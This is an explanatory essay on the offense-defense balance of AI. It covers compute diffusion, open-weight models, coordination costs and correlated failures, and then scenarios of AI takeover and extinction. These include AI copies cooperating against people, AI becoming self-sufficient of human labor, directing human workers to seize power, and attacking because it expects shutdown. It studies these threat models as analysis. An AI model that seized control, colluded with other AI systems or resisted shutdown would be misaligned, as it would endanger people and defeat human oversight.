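Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the developers who spend the most on training AI usually reach a new capability first. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Chips had come to do more computing per dollar, and better algorithms needed less computing. If a developer spends i dollars, the model's performance p is

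p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h gives the amount of computing that the money buys, and f_a gives the performance that this much computing achieves. When either improves, people with small budgets can build what only the leaders could build before. But the leaders' money goes further too, so they move on to capabilities that nobody else has.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that computing per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. If a dangerous capability followed both trends, the cost of training a model that had it would fall each year by a factor of

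2^(1/2) × 2^(4/3) ≈ 3.6

A model that initially cost $100 million would cost $1 million after just over three and a half years. In the meantime, the leader could use it, and then better models, to protect everyone else. Mozilla did something like this when it used Anthropic's model to fix flaws in Firefox before most attackers had a comparable tool.

A head start helps only if it is longer than the time defenders need, and publishing a model can cut it from years to months. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who downloads them avoids the cost of training. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model scored about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models had 6–7 months earlier.

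The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap between open and closed models at 4–7 months in July 2026, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and the model did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer can't recall it. Thieves who steal a closed model's weights avoid the training costs, as do people who download an open model.

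Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws and sent out the fixes in less than six months, but it takes longer than that to test a vaccine and deliver it to most of the world, or to replace old factory equipment that no longer gets patches. Even in software, the work may take longer than the head start allows. After the PHP emergency and other serious disclosures in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expected the rise in newly discovered vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

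A lead also shrinks when a task leaves little room for improvement. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget hardly improves them. If a dangerous task had a similar ceiling, smaller developers would catch up. Pilz and colleagues think the leader might keep a substantial advantage even then by running many more copies of its model.

More copies may not help in fields where attacking is much easier than protecting. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The biggest spenders may not be the first to reach a dangerous capability, because specialized biological models can be cheap to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing as the language model GPT-3. The *International AI Safety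 Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, however, mid-2025 models gave novices no clear help.

### Who has to cooperate?

Even a developer with a large lead can't protect people who don't cooperate. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that AI attacks usually take less coordination and planning than AI defenses. For example, one person can make a convincing fake video with easily available tools, but to counter it, several platforms may have to detect the video, agree on a response, and keep up as forgers adapt.

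Suppose a defense works only if ten organizations all do their part, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Whether this undermines the leader's head start depends on how many organizations have to act. When a model finds a flaw in Firefox, Mozilla can write one fix for everyone, and users only have to restart their browsers. When it finds a flaw in equipment that thousands of hospitals use, each hospital may have to schedule the repair. So Pilz and colleagues' argument is strongest when one organization can protect everyone else, while Corsi and colleagues' is strongest when many organizations have to act separately.

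Corsi and colleagues argue for this asymmetry but don't measure it. They also regard AI itself as broadly neutral, because the same system may favor attackers in one use and defenders in another.

Attackers also need many things to go right. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), attackers commonly have to take several steps, and each gives defenders an opportunity to detect them. If an attack takes ten steps and each has a 90% chance of going unnoticed, the attacker has a 35% chance of finishing unnoticed, the same as the ten organizations' chance of success.

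*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents attacked other teams' computer systems while defending their own. When the researchers counted a defense as successful only if the system also stayed available to its users, they found no statistically significant difference between the attackers' and defenders' success rates. This is evidence against a large, universal advantage for attacking agents, though it doesn't prove that the two sides were equal.

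### Copies, speed and shared models

Any cheap, widely held technology would cause some of these problems. Bostrom's easily made nuclear bomb, for example, would be dangerous whether or not AI helped to design it. Drones have also become cheap enough for small groups to buy.

AI is unusual because people can use it to copy skilled labor. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer can run many copies once training is over. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky considers a future AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do from a computer. He estimates that if it is built around 2036, the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

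If a shortage of skilled people has held down the number of cyberattacks, as Murphy and Stone argue, copying could end the shortage. But copying could also help organizations that have never been able to hire experts. Attackers can already choose the weakest targets, so bringing the weakest defenders up to a decent standard might prevent many attacks. Those defenders would have to pay for the computing and decide how far to trust an agent with live systems, which is the difficulty Chismon raised.

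AI's speed favors whichever side has less work that AI can't speed up. Defenders still have to wait for users to install patches and for immune systems to respond to vaccines, while attackers may have to wait for materials.

Relying on the same model everywhere makes very large failures more likely. Suppose 1,000 companies use AI to watch for intruders, and each company's system misses 1% of possible attack methods. If the systems' blind spots are unrelated, an attacker who tries one method on every company will get past about ten of them. If the systems are copies of one model, the attacker has a 99% chance of getting past none and a 1% chance of getting past all 1,000. The average is ten in both cases, but society could cope with ten break-ins much more easily than with 1,000 at once.

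Companies that run the same ordinary software have this problem as well. A problem specific to AI is that the systems people use for defense could join an attack. Some people hope that if many companies and governments have AI, none of them will be able to overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that this would help little if the AI systems cooperated against people. He assumes such cooperation for the sake of argument and doesn't try to show that it is likely.

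### Rival states

States fit the historical pattern better, because each of them is both a possible attacker and a possible victim. If AI makes sabotage easier for one government, it will soon do the same for that government's rivals. States may also differ less in capability. Pilz and colleagues think well-resourced states could train models close to the best available, or might try to steal them.

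A small lead can matter a great deal in a direct contest. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a slightly faster program can profit from opportunities before its rivals react. A fight between two groups of drones may work the same way. But an army that wants to hold territory also needs fuel, troops and ground it can cross, and a slightly better model doesn't supply those. Nuclear deterrence should also survive a rival's small lead, unless AI lets one state find and destroy nearly all of another's nuclear weapons.

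In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster instead of trying to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down. They propose making the systems that American AI depends on more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. One attraction is that nobody has to predict which state will lead.

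### Weaknesses that the attacker doesn't share

Tabarrok argued that the balance between states is stable because attackers must also defend themselves. O'Keefe doubts that this would restrain an AI attacker, since machines don't need clean air and can't catch diseases. A government that released a deadly germ would have to protect its own population from it, but an AI system might not have to protect anything, so defenders could face enormous costs while the attacker spent nothing on its own safety.

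States also expect their rivals to copy new weapons sooner or later, which gives them a reason to develop defenses against their own inventions. O'Keefe suggests that an AI system might keep its weapons from being copied by relying on science that people find hard to understand, or might win before anyone had time to copy them.

A reader who replied to O'Keefe pointed out that people already have weapons that could make the planet unfit for civilization, and that the main defense has been to persuade each other not to use them, which is easier when the victor also needs a habitable planet. O'Keefe agreed that an attacker without that need would be very different. But he thought the offense-defense balance would still matter, for instance in judging whether people could keep AI systems from seizing control of nuclear weapons.

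O'Keefe's argument has an important condition, which he states himself: the AI system must no longer need human labor.

### How long will AI need people?

At present, AI runs on chips that wear out, in data centers that need electricity, and people operate the mines, factories and power plants that supply them. The research group AI Impacts argued that if an AI system suddenly killed everyone, it would probably doom itself. The power grid would fail without workers, and chips last only about five to seven years. Chip-making is a good example of the fragile systems Persson and Savulescu describe, because it needs many specialists and suppliers at once.

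Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, and two colleagues studied whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he concludes that it would be very hard but not impossible. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI system would therefore have to continue its attack without human support after society had collapsed. It would also need extinction as a goal, control over key physical systems, and help from people who didn't realize what they were helping with.

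In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how soon AI could survive without humans. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could maintain and expand its chips, robots and power supply after every human had died. She thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee, a journalist, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

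Cotra and Lee disagree most about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are held back more by poor software than by poor bodies, so better AI could quickly make them useful. Lee thinks the robots break down too often and have hands far less capable than human ones. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years after a good prototype exists to produce 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots.

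The time needed to build 100 million humanoid robots depends heavily on how fast production grows. Cotra says that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands a year. For a rough calculation, suppose they make 10,000 this year and none wear out. Reaching 100 million would take 14 years if production doubled every year, or about nine if it tripled. It would take longer if the robots wore out quickly.

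Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough to run the factories. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the industry's unwritten knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks that highly capable AI might bypass conventional robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

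An AI system could take power long before it was self-sufficient, by directing human workers. *The industrial explosion* describes AI-directed human labor as an early stage of rapid economic growth, before robot factories can reproduce themselves, and estimates that it could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Cotra suggests a mostly automated society might need only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would need tens of millions, and hopes they wouldn't tolerate it. But an AI system that needed some people would have a reason to keep them alive, so this dependence protects better against extinction than against a takeover.

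The dependence will probably last for at least several years because factories and mines change slowly. A more precise estimate is hard to give when two informed people disagree by decades. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to end the dependence, since every task they automate saves wages or increases production.

### Could well-behaved AI protect people?

If people can't count on that dependence, they may need their own AI systems for protection. In his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, the researcher Steven Byrnes was pessimistic that this would work. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with broadly human abilities.) Knowing how to build a safe system doesn't stop someone else from carelessly building a dangerous one. The owners of a safe system may not trust it enough to let it act quickly, and they would normally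 want it to respect laws and social norms. A dangerous system would have no such limits, and Byrnes thought it could destroy things more easily than its opponents could protect them.

Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, examine the legal limits in more detail. A private security company running a defensive AI could protect its clients' computers but do little elsewhere. A police force could act only after an AI system had broken the law, and only within its own territory. An army or a secret service could act abroad, but might start a war. An attacking AI could ignore all of these restrictions.

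This asymmetry is legal, not physical, so legislators could reduce it. But Barten and Martin warn that giving defensive AI wider powers might create new dangers. They also point out that lawful defenders may have money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities.

Barten and Martin recommend several layers of imperfect protection. If an attack has to get through four independent layers and each stops 80% of attacks, only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, succeed. But if attackers can find another route with only one such layer, 20% succeed. Their "single domain theorem" is that the whole defense fails if an attacker can win in one field and winning there is enough to take over.

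The theorem is the attack-surface argument applied to civilization as a whole, and it is true almost by definition. Its importance depends on whether any such field exists. Barten and Martin suggest that an extremely deadly biological weapon might be enough, and rate biology as strongly favoring attackers, but they call their ratings speculative. They conclude that the overall balance is uncertain, and that the world could therefore be in danger even if developers learned to make AI do what its owners intend.

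Dependence on human labor may not deter every AI system from attacking either. Barten and Martin argue that an AI might attack with little chance of success because it was overconfident, or because it expected its developers to shut it down anyway. A person who misuses AI may not care whether the AI survives.

Some protections would work against all of these attackers. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that securing critical infrastructure would help against uncontrolled AI, hostile states and a company trying to seize power. Clean indoor air would reduce infections no matter who released the germ. Such protections are especially useful when nobody yet knows who is attacking. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and establishing who was responsible proved key to deciding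 how countries should respond.
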